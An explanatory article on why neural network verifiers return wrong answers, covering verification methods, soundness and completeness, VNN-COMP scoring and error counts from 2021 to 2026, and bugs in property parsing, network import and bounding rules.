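# Bugs in neural network verifiers: why they are common and how they are found

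## What does a neural network verifier do, and what counts as a bug in it?

A neural network verifier takes a trained network and a requirement on its behaviour, and tries to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in some region. If the network violates the requirement somewhere in that region, the verifier should find an input where it does. Testing cannot give the same assurance. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the input space is effectively infinite, so a network can do well on a large sample and still fail on inputs nobody tried. People want proofs mainly where a wrong output is dangerous. For example, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, checked ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which networks choose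 a manoeuvre from the position and speed of an approaching plane.

A verifier is itself software, often complicated, and a mistake in its code can cause it to report something false as proven.

### The question a verifier answers

The networks here are mostly feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass from an input layer through a series of layers to the output, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every result. The usual choice in verification is ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(x, 0). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Without activation functions, the whole network would reduce to a single linear map and be easy to verify. Verification is NP-complete even when the activation functions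 are piecewise-linear, like ReLU. Shmuel and Katz (2026) note in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that the space of cases to search grows exponentially with the number of activation neurons.

*DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes the standard form of a verification query. A query consists of one network and one property, and the property consists of an input region and an output region. The verifier must determine whether the network maps any input in the input region to an output in the output region. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none does.

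The output region usually describes the bad behaviour. UNSAT therefore means that no allowed input triggers that behaviour, so the network is safe in that respect. SAT means that some allowed input does trigger it, and the verifier should provide such an input as a counterexample. For example, suppose an image classifier should keep the label "stop sign" under small changes to the pixels. The input region holds every image within some distance ε of the original photograph, and the output region holds every output in which another label scores at least as high as "stop sign".

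Most tools read the network from a file in ONNX, a general format that stores a trained model as a graph of operations. The property is written in VNN-LIB, a small text language for constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the network and the property are kept separate so that a verifier can work on the same model file that runs in deployment.

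### A network small enough to check by hand

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and two outputs:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

Both inputs range over [−1, 1]. Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on earlier layers. Its simplest form gives each quantity an interval, from the lowest to the highest value it could reach if the quantities used to compute it varied independently.

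| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| z₁ and z₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z₁ + 3z₂ | [0, 8] | [0, 6] |
| −z₁ + 2z₂ | [−2, 4] | [−2, 4] |
| y₁ | [0, 8] | [0, 6] |
| y₂ | [−20, 0] | [−16, 0] |

Suppose the requirement is that y₁ never falls below y₂, perhaps because the first output stands for the correct class. The bad region is y₁ < y₂. Since the interval bounds give y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, no input can reach the bad region, and the answer is UNSAT. This proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs with a few additions and multiplications.

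Now suppose the requirement is that y₁ stays at or below 6.5. The network meets it, since y₁ peaks at 6, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. But the interval bound is 8, which does not rule out a violation. For y₁ to reach 8, z₁ and z₂ would both have to be 2, which requires x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it treats neurons as independent even though they depend on the same inputs. Wang and colleagues call this the dependency problem. Their smallest example is 2x − x for x in [0, 1], where the true range is [0, 1] but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2].

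If the limit on y₁ were 5 instead of 6.5, the requirement would be false, and running the network once on the point (1, −1) would show this.

### How verifiers reach an answer

Surveys divide the methods differently (Liu and colleagues use three headings), but four families cover most of them.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with a solver for some kind of arithmetic, in this case linear constraints. Each neuron's value becomes a variable, and everything except the ReLUs becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex algorithm handles well. Reluplex, an SMT solver from 2017 built for neural networks, first finds values that satisfy this linear part, even if some of them violate the ReLU relations, and then repairs the violated ReLUs one at a time. When the repairs to a neuron exceed a set number, the solver splits the query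 into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, and the neuron's ReLU becomes a linear constraint in each. If some branch yields values that satisfy every constraint, the answer is SAT and the values contain the counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the answer is UNSAT. Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the solver now replaces the one-at-a-time repairs with an optimiser that minimises the total violation, while keeping the case splits.

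Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) hands the same case analysis to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, take a ReLU y = max(x, 0) whose input lies between a negative l and a positive u, and write it as four inequalities with one extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

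Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A ReLU that stays active, or stays inactive, over the whole input region doesn't need this variable. A large share of the ReLUs in their networks were like this, which is one reason they could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. In the small network above, the input to z₃ never drops below zero, so three binary variables are enough. The verifier adds the bad region as a further constraint, and if the optimiser finds the whole system infeasible, the answer is UNSAT. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives an ordinary linear program (LP), which is much faster to solve but also allows combinations of values that no real input produces. An infeasible LP therefore still proves the property, but a feasible one doesn't show whether the property holds.

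Reachability methods compute the set of outputs that the network can produce and check whether it touches the bad region. The difficulty is representing sets in a form that the layers can transform with little computation. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University whose latest version is the subject of *NNV3* (2026), uses star sets. A star set is a centre point plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. To apply a linear layer, NNV only has to transform the centre and the vectors. A ReLU whose input can have either sign splits the star in two, one piece for each case, so the number of pieces can double with every such neuron. An approximate version keeps a single, somewhat larger star instead. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes that the exact computation is often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional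 systems.

Abstract interpretation, which comes from the analysis of ordinary programs, also moves sets forward through the layers, but it works from the outset with simple shapes that enclose all the true values. The intervals above are the crudest shape. Linear bounds do better because they stay expressed in terms of the inputs. Consider again a ReLU whose input x runs from a negative l to a positive u. A straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) bounds it from above, with the formula u(x − l)/(u − l), and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. Replacing the bent function by such bounds is a relaxation. In the small network l = −2 and u = 2, so z₁ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Substituting both gives

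z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 ≤ 7

which improves on 8 but still does not prove that y₁ stays at or below 6.5.

Branch and bound first runs a fast bounding method. If the bounds leave the query undecided, it divides the query into smaller cases and bounds each one again. In the small network, a single split on z₁ is enough. If z₁ is active, it equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, and the bound on z₁ + 3z₂ becomes 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, which is at most 6. If z₁ is inactive, it equals zero, and the bound becomes 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 3, which is also at most 6. Both bounds are below 6.5, so the property holds. Splitting the inputs also works. Cutting the range of x₂ at 0 and then at −0.5 leaves three pieces, on which plain intervals bound y₁ by 6.5, 5.5 and 5.

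Splitting a neuron helps only if the bound computation uses the constraint that the split adds. With plain intervals, the case where z₁ is active still gives 8. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a related weakness in linear bound propagation, which bounds each neuron independently and cannot by itself carry the split constraints. β-CROWN builds them into the propagation with extra multipliers, which it optimises along with the slopes α.

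The leading tools use branch and bound to combine methods from different families. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' own descriptions of the tools entered in this yearly contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and uses MILP on smaller networks. NNV first searches for a counterexample by simulation, then tries progressively tighter approximations, and computes exact star sets only if those fail. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, combines bound propagation, zonotopes (symmetric many-sided shapes), star sets, MILP and a branch-and-bound solver.

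### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved actually holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. Liu and colleagues say that a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation of a property that holds. In theory, SMT, MILP and exact star sets meet both conditions on ReLU networks. A single pass of bound propagation does not, as the limit of 6.5 showed. In practice, users set time limits. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries, though raising the limit lets it resolve more.

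A program that returned "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless, so developers compete on how many queries their tools can settle. They rely on the underlying method to make those tools sound.

But the theorem covers the method, usually in exact real-number arithmetic, and not the code. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that a verifier with a rigorous design can still be unsound because of errors in the implementation. In the small network, the upper bounds on z₁ and z₂ both end in "+ 1". If a programmer forgot that constant, the upper bound on y₁ would be 3 instead of 7, and the verifier would return UNSAT for the requirement that y₁ stay at or below 5, even though the point (1, −1) violates it. If the programmer doubled the constant instead, the bound would rise to 11. This mistake would only weaken the verifier, which would leave more queries undecided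 but prove nothing false.

### Which failures are bugs

A false UNSAT occurs when a verifier reports a property as proved even though a counterexample exists. This is a soundness failure in the strict sense.

A false SAT occurs when the verifier reports a violation of a property that holds. Since no valid counterexample exists, the verifier usually supplies an invalid one. Elsaleh and Katz check whether the supposed counterexample lies outside the input region, or lies inside it but the network's actual output on it falls outside the output region. A verifier can also return an invalid counterexample with a correct verdict, when the property does fail but at some other input. This is still a bug, because the returned input does not demonstrate the violation.

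A verifier can also crash, stopping with an error and giving no verdict. Crashes can make a tool unusable on some networks, but they don't mislead anyone about the network being verified.

Timeouts and answers of "unknown" are not bugs. The problem is hard and approximations are loose, so a verifier may answer "unknown" for the limit of 6.5 because its bound is 8. Reporting SAT at that point is a problem, though conventions on this have varied. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses the term "false alarm" for cases where an over-approximation reaches the bad region but the network itself does not. The framework of Liu and colleagues allows an incomplete solver to return "violated" based on an over-approximation alone, and treats a wrong answer of that kind as incompleteness. Where a SAT answer must come with a counterexample,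 as in VNN-COMP, the same behaviour is an error.

Not every false UNSAT comes from faulty code, either. SobolBox, one of the 2026 competition entrants, evaluates a network at many points, searches for the extremes of its outputs, and returns UNSAT when the range it has found does not overlap the bad region. Its developer's description, which Ladner and colleagues reprint, calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, so SobolBox can return a false UNSAT while working as intended. The great majority of verifiers are meant to prove their answers, and a false UNSAT from one of them means that something is broken.

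A false UNSAT is the most serious failure because an engineer who believes that no counterexample exists may put the network to use in an aircraft or a car, where some input could still make it behave dangerously. A false SAT only wastes some time, since the engineer can run the network on the counterexample, see that nothing bad happens, and suspect the tool.

A false UNSAT is also the hardest failure to notice. An UNSAT answer normally comes with nothing to run or inspect, so exposing a false one requires a counterexample from another source, and for hard queries none may be available. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that when no tool in the competition finds a valid counterexample, the evaluation assumes the verifiers are sound and treats the network as robust.

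Zhou and colleagues report that in 2023, under that arrangement, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of queries on vision transformers, a type of image classifier. None of the participating tools found a counterexample to any of them, and Marabou reported every property in the set as proved. That result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The scoring had not exposed the error because no other tool had a counterexample to contradict Marabou's claim.

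## How often do verifiers return wrong answers?

Nobody knows the true error rate of neural network verifiers. A false UNSAT goes unnoticed until someone finds a counterexample, so every published count includes only the errors that people have found. They found most of these by running several verifiers on the same queries and comparing the answers.

### The first comparison of published tools

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, ran four verifiers on 769 queries. Two were published programs, Reluplex and Planet. Both split ReLUs into active and inactive cases, but Reluplex waits until its search gets stuck, whereas Planet splits eagerly. The team wrote the other two, one using MILP and one using branch and bound. When one verifier answered SAT and another UNSAT, the team ran the network on the counterexample from the SAT answer. If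 the output broke the property, the UNSAT answer was wrong.

Of the 769 queries, 500 concerned a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. For three of these, Reluplex reported a false property as proved. That is a low error rate, but false proofs are the dangerous kind of error. The team confirmed the other tools' counterexamples by evaluating them with Reluplex's own code, and Reluplex's developers traced the errors to numerical instability.

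Reluplex did much worse on TwinStream, a set of 81 networks that the team built so that the right answer was known. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network, which receive the same inputs. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, the margin. The output therefore always equals the margin, and the property "the output is positive" holds for every input. Reluplex reported a violation on 16 of the 27 networks with a margin of 0.01, on one network with a margin of 1, and on none of the 27 networks with a margin of 10. Reluplex's own evaluation again showed that all 17 counterexamples were invalid. Reluplex answered 43 of the 81 queries correctly and left 21 open, so 17 of its 60 answers, more than a quarter, were wrong.

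The TwinStream rate is weak evidence of how often verifiers err in ordinary use, because the networks had random weights and a very unusual structure. But it shows that an error rate depends strongly on the choice of queries. A small numerical error is enough to push a computed output below zero when the margin is 0.01, but not when it is 10.

In a later version of the paper, Bunel and colleagues compared four variants of their own MILP verifier on the collision queries, and three returned some invalid counterexamples. Those three stopped as soon as the optimiser found a solution with an output of exactly zero, and because the encoding involved large constants, some of these solutions were not real violations. The fourth minimised the output instead of stopping at zero and answered all 500 queries correctly.

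### How the competition scores a wrong answer

Most of the later evidence comes from VNN-COMP. At the first contest, in 2020, participants ran their own tools and reported the results. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool on rented cloud machines, which makes the answers much easier to compare.

A tool now gets 10 points for a correct answer, SAT or UNSAT, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. It gets no points for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". The organisers group related queries into benchmarks, add up each tool's points on each benchmark, and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A tool's final score is the sum of its rescaled totals.

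The penalty was 100 points in 2021 and 2022, and the organisers later raised it to 150. They also used to give small bonuses to the fastest tools, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report dropping that year. Suppose a tool has probability p of being right on some query. Answering gains points on average only if

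10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed 93.75%. Under the old penalty the threshold was about 91%. A developer who doubts a technique more than this should make the tool return "unknown" instead.

That calculation assumes that the organisers catch every error, but they don't catch every wrong UNSAT answer, because they generally have no answer key. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) set out the rule that still applies in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. When tools disagree, the tool that answered SAT must provide a valid counterexample. If it does, the tools that answered UNSAT receive the penalty. If no tool provides one, the UNSAT answers earn their 10 points even if they are wrong.

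The penalty gives developers a strong reason to check counterexamples before returning them and to fix any false UNSAT that a competitor is likely to expose. It gives them much less reason to worry about false UNSATs on queries where counterexamples are very hard to find.

### The 2021 results

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists 58 mismatched results: 26 from Marabou, 14 from Debona, 12 from NNV, 5 from NV.jl and 1 from Venus. The other seven tools had none. Together, the tools received credit for about 4,400 answers, so roughly 1.3% of all answers were mismatches.

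The 2021 competition rules did not require a tool to supply a counterexample with a SAT answer, so the organisers had to judge disagreements without one. They considered a majority vote, but for the published results they counted an answer as incorrect only if a single tool differed from all the others. If two tools shared the unusual answer, or if only two tools had answered and they disagreed, the query did not count. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the odd tool out may sometimes have been right. The rule could also miss errors that two tools shared, a real possibility because Debona had started as a copy of VeriNet, another entrant. The choice of rule helped decide third place, which the organisers ended up awarding twice.

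The scores on individual benchmarks show that the mismatches were not spread evenly. One benchmark had 60 queries about two classifiers of handwritten digits with pooling layers, which replace a group of neighbouring values with their average or maximum. Marabou scored −2,260 on it, with 34 correct answers at 10 points each and 26 incorrect ones at −100 each. All of Marabou's mismatches in the contest therefore came from this benchmark. In each of the 26 cases, Marabou reported a violation of a property that other tools had proved.

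NNV erred in the opposite direction on the same 60 queries. It declared every property proved, including seven that five other tools reported as violated. If those tools were right, NNV produced seven false UNSATs on a single benchmark. Judging by its scores, 12 of Debona's 14 mismatches also came from one benchmark, made up of networks that look up positions in a database.

### What changed before 2026

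Counts of incorrect results from 2021 and 2026 are hard to compare because the meaning of "incorrect result" changed. The 2022 contest introduced a standard file format for counterexamples and a rule that a disputed SAT answer needs a valid counterexample. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) head their table of errors "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Such a table groups false proofs with correctly reported violations that lacked a usable counterexample. The organisers kept the heading in 2026 and also tightened their validation of counterexamples that year.

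The contest also grew, from seven tools in the final ranking in 2025 to thirteen in 2026. The 2026 regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 queries in total.

### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track, from eight of the thirteen tools. The table below lists each tool's incorrect results alongside the answers it received credit for.

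| Tool | Incorrect | Credited | Share incorrect | Where the incorrect results fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 79% | 17 benchmarks, including 661 in SafeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 3.4% | SafeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 4.0% | SafeNLP 54, MalBeWare 2, ACAS Xu 1, Cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | 0.9% | SAT ReLU 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 0.6% | Dist Shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
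| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | 0.4% | cGAN 2 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | 0.06% | SAT ReLU 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 0.03% | SoundnessBench 1 |

The remaining five, vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v, had no incorrect results. Vibecheck's clean record covers 3,108 credited answers and PyRAT's covers 2,679.

Across all thirteen tools, 4.4% of answers were incorrect. Without Agate, the rate was 0.7%, or 180 of about 24,300 answers. That is lower than in 2021, even though a missing or invalid counterexample now counts as an error. The tools may have improved, but the comparison is only weak evidence of this because the queries and most of the tools were different.

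SafeNLP accounts for 801 of the 1,135 incorrect results. It consists of 1,080 queries about one small network that classifies sentences. The network has 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, so size was clearly not the difficulty. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled every SafeNLP query without an error, and ten of the thirteen tools took no penalty on it. Since all the queries share one network, a single bug in a tool can easily produce dozens of wrong answers. The number of distinct bugs is therefore probably far smaller than the number of wrong answers in the table.

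Two other benchmarks, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, exist to test the verifiers themselves. They contain only 160 of the 3,373 queries but account for 24 of the 180 incorrect results from tools other than Agate. Every incorrect result from α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple (a deliberately minimal verifier that a competition organiser entered as a baseline) came from these two benchmarks, so without them the contest would not have shown that these three tools could be wrong.

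The penalties lowered some tools' scores a lot. NeuralSAT had 963 correct answers on SafeNLP, worth 9,630 points, but its 86 penalties brought the total down to −3,270. The organisers count a negative benchmark total as zero. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" on all 94 queries it got wrong, its final score would have been about 140 points higher, and it would have finished third instead of fourth.

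Counting negative totals as zero also limits the penalty for wrong answers. Agate's total on SafeNLP was −97,530 points, which counted as zero, just as −10 would have. Once a tool's total on a benchmark is below zero, further errors there lower its score only if it would otherwise have finished above zero.

### Very different failures in the same column

Most of Agate's 955 incorrect results probably came from a single bug. Agate is an early version of a verifier by David Shriver, who entered without a team. He says that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid, and that he has since fixed it and extended his tests. The scores fit this account. Agate received no credit for any SAT answer in the regular track. On SafeNLP it took 661 penalties, and the two leading tools each found 662 violated properties there, so Agate was apparently finding real violations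 but returning invalid counterexamples for them.

That can't explain every case, though. One benchmark has 69 queries about networks used to plan the operation of power grids. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of those properties, leaving seven that might be violated, but Agate received 15 penalties, so at least eight of the penalties must have been for properties that α,β-CROWN proved. The same calculation on two other benchmarks brings the total to at least 14. In these cases, both Agate's verdict and its counterexample were wrong, unless α,β-CROWN's proofs were unsound.

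SobolBox could have made its two errors without a bug, because its UNSAT answers are not proofs. Both errors were in a benchmark of 21 queries about image-generating networks, where SobolBox found 10 violations and received credit for nine UNSAT answers. No other tool proved more than eight of those properties. Across the regular track, SobolBox received credit for 204 UNSAT answers, worth 2,040 points before rescaling, and lost 300 points in penalties. Most of these answers are probably true, since other tools proved many properties in the same benchmarks, but they earned the same points as proofs without being proofs.

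Like SobolBox, NNV and its Python successor n2v can return answers without proving them. For networks too large for their exact methods, both include conformal inference, a statistical technique that NNV's developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees. The published totals do not separate these answers from proven ones.

For other tools, the column doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. One example is ACT, a framework from the University of New South Wales, on the Dist Shift benchmark. Six other tools found that 64 of the benchmark's 72 properties hold and that the other eight fail. ACT received credit for proving 64 properties and finding one violation, and it received seven penalties, almost certainly for the seven remaining violated properties. It could have received them either for declaring those properties proved (seven false UNSATs) or for correctly reporting the violations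 but giving unusable counterexamples. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the tool.

### Errors that nobody exposed

A large error can go uncounted, as one did in the 2023 vision-transformer benchmark, where Marabou unsoundly reported that it had proved every property. The odd-one-out rule of 2021 would not have caught the error, because no other tool reported a violation. The newer rule requiring a counterexample did not catch it either, because it applies only to SAT answers. Marabou's answers therefore all counted as correct proofs.

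An undetected error of this sort also affects the other tools' scores, because the totals on each benchmark are scaled proportionally so that the best becomes 100. A tool that wrongly claims to have proved every property therefore reduces the points its competitors receive for genuine proofs.

The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. It now has 200 queries on two networks, and ACT returned UNSAT on all 200. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the properties, vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. No tool found a counterexample. ACT scored the full 100 points, and α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 for its 123 proofs.

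ACT's answers may all be true. Its method could suit these networks particularly well, and nothing in the results contradicts its answers. But it did not outperform the leading tools on other image classifiers. On a benchmark of networks trained on CIFAR-100 images, ACT proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The contest has no way to determine whether ACT's results are a breakthrough on transformers or a repeat of what happened in 2023. Determining that would take a counterexample or an independent check of at least the 77 queries that α,β-CROWN left open.

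The counts miss some errors. In 2021 the organisers sent each team its results for review, and they sometimes reran benchmarks so that the results would match what the team expected. Teams also choose which benchmarks to enter. Bright had no recorded wrong answers in 2026, but it entered only 11 benchmarks, while vibecheck entered all of them. A developer who knows that a tool returns wrong answers on some type of network can leave out the benchmarks that use it.

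The counts also come from frozen versions of the tools, which people may no longer use. Several teams ask users to download a different version. The α,β-CROWN developers, for instance, keep a separate copy of their code for reproducing the competition results and direct everyone else to the main version. Agate's 955 errors will stay in the published record, although its developer has fixed the bug that caused most of them. The record also omits any bugs that developers have introduced since July 2026.

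## Which parts of a verifier produce wrong answers?

A verifier reads the property, loads the network, and computes bounds on the network's values. It may also split the problem into cases or pass part of it to an outside solver, and if it finds a counterexample, it writes it to a file. A mistake in reading the property or loading the network makes the tool check something other than what the user specified. A mistake in a later stage gives a wrong result for the intended problem. The user can't tell which kind of mistake has happened, because the verdict is a single word in both cases.

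### Reading the property

For the stop-sign classifier, the VNN-LIB file gives the permitted range of every pixel and lists the failure conditions, one for each wrong label that could score at least as high as "stop sign". If the parser skips one of these conditions, the verifier may return UNSAT even though a counterexample exists. The verifier can also return SAT without a real counterexample if the parser counts too many outputs as failures.

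VNN-LIB 1.0 made such mistakes easy. It never defined its syntax precisely and had no standard parser. Ladner and colleagues report that every team had to write its own, and that the tools came to accept slightly different versions of the language. Roy and colleagues call some of these variants mutually incompatible. Version 1.0 also lacked a formal semantics, which would have defined the exact mathematical problem that each file represents. If two developers read a file differently, they couldn't use the standard to determine who was right.

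Parsers for the newer format can also have gaps. Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities when David Shriver entered the tool in the 2026 competition. The difference between < and ≤ matters when a network can reach a limit exactly. Suppose an output can rise to 5 but no higher. If the bad region is "output greater than 5", the property holds, but a parser that reads "greater than" as "at least" causes a false SAT. The opposite misreading causes a false UNSAT when the bad region is "output at least 5". Shriver does not say how Agate handled strict inequalities.

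People also altered networks to work around the limits of version 1.0 of the language, which assumed one network with one input and one output and could not express a relation between the output and the input. One competition benchmark tests whether an aircraft controller stays close to a linear function of its input. Its designers had to add a connection that carries the input through to the output, followed by a linear layer. In a power-grid benchmark, the network includes the formulas for checking the grid's constraints, including sines and cosines. A mistake in these extra layers would give every verifier the same wrong problem, so comparing their answers would not reveal it.

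Version 2.0, released in 2026, fixes most of this. A file now begins with a version number and declares each network, with the number type and shape of every input and output. Version 1.0 named the inputs X0, X1 and so on, even for an image with rows, columns and colour channels. In version 2.0, X[0,2] means row 0, column 2, and the user must give an index for every dimension. The declared number type determines whether the solver reasons about, for example, 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point values, which a 1.0 file could not specify. A query can also involve several networks, several copies of one network, or the values in hidden layers.

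Roy and colleagues wrote a formal grammar, type system and semantics for the language and encoded them in Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs. This makes it possible to prove that a tool interprets queries correctly, though each tool still needs its own proof. The standard also includes parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml.

Adoption of version 2.0 was quick but incomplete. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track had a 2.0 version, but tools used the 1.0 file when the 2.0 file contained constructs they didn't support. SobolBox accepts only 1.0 files. The organisers hope to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

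### An "or" that kept only its last part

A verifier can parse its input correctly and still mishandle the result later. Troxell and colleagues found such a bug in an open-source verifier, which they leave unnamed because their paper was under anonymous review. An optional early pass used mixed-integer programming to try to settle the query before the main search. When the bad region consisted of several alternatives joined by "or", this pass checked them one at a time.

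The early pass should return SAT if any alternative is reachable, UNSAT only if all are unreachable, and "unknown" otherwise. Instead, it appeared to return the result for the last alternative it checked.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and exactly one of the nine wrong labels can beat the right one. If that label comes last, the pass correctly returns SAT. If it comes in any of the other eight positions and the optimiser rules out the last label, the pass incorrectly returns UNSAT. The verdict can therefore depend on the order of the wrong labels, even though that order has no logical meaning.

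This bug could produce false proofs but not a false SAT, because if no alternative is reachable, the last one isn't either. It was easy to miss because it appeared only when the early pass was switched on and the property had an unreachable last alternative and a reachable earlier one. The developers have since accepted a fix from Troxell and colleagues that combines the results correctly.

### Importing the network

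The importer translates each operation in the ONNX file into the verifier's own representation. If it translates one incorrectly, the verifier analyzes a different network from the one in the file, and its answer may be wrong even if the analysis itself has no bugs.

In the small network from earlier, one import mistake is enough to produce a wrong answer. The second layer computes ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂). Suppose the importer swaps the rows and columns of the weight matrix, which is an easy mistake because a flag in ONNX's standard matrix operation controls whether they are swapped. The first neuron becomes ReLU(z₁ − z₂). Since z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0 and 2, the verifier finds that y₁ is at most 2 and returns UNSAT for the requirement that y₁ stay at or below 5. But the real network outputs y₁ = 6 at the point (1, −1). A check on the matrix's dimensions would not catch the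 swap because the matrix has two rows and two columns.

ONNX has no formal semantics, which makes it harder to define what a correct importer should do. A working group formed in 2024 to write a formal semantics for part of the format, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. The definitions of operations also change between ONNX versions. VNN-LIB 2.0 handles this by defining the meaning of the network in a separate component for each ONNX version, and the verifier reads the version number from the model file. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes fail to record which ONNX version they used in a verification.

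Importers often fail safely by rejecting a network, which is inconvenient but doesn't produce a wrong answer. On the 225 queries that Troxell and colleagues used, nnenum stopped with an error or rejected the network 77 times, Marabou 57, PyRAT 40 and NeuralSAT 12, while α,β-CROWN accepted all of them. Wrong answers can arise when an importer accepts an operation that it only partly supports.

When an import error causes a SAT answer, running the original file on the supposed counterexample will often expose it. This check can't expose an import error behind an UNSAT answer, because there is no counterexample to run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even with a perfect import, rounding can make the running network produce outputs that the verifier's bounds do not cover.

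### Bounding each operation

A verifier needs a rule for computing the bounds of each operation, and any of these rules can contain an algebra mistake. For a ReLU whose input x lies in [−1, 3], the correct upper line runs from (−1, 0) to (3, 3) and has the formula 0.75(x + 1). If a programmer leaves out the offset and writes 0.75x, the line gives 2.25 at x = 3, where the ReLU outputs 3. Since the line never rises above 2.25 on this range, the verifier would "prove" that the output is at most 2.5, which is false.

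The faulty line touches the ReLU at x = 0 and lies below it everywhere else, so it is an upper bound only at that point. Many verdicts would still be right. If the property's upper limit on the output is 3 or higher, the property is true anyway. If the limit is below 2.25, the verifier can't prove the property even with the faulty line. The verifier gives a false UNSAT only when the limit is at least 2.25 but less than 3, so a developer whose tests all use limits outside that range wouldn't notice the bug.

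Checking that the lower bound is never above the upper one would catch this slip. The lower line is αx, with α between 0 and 1. This line is above the faulty upper line at x = −1 if α is less than 0.75, and at x = 3 if α is more than 0.75. But the check can miss a smaller slip. With an offset of 0.3 instead of 0.75, and α = 0.5, the lines don't cross between x = −1 and x = 3, although the upper one gives only 2.55 at x = 3, where the true value is 3.

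*ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing bounding rules, with an automatic check that each rule is sound. Its developers made small random changes to correct rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus, a maximum with a minimum, or a lower bound with an upper bound. The check found errors in the altered rules for every operation they tried. Because these bugs were planted, the results don't show how often programmers make such mistakes. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a similar check that covers all networks whose layers stay below a chosen size.

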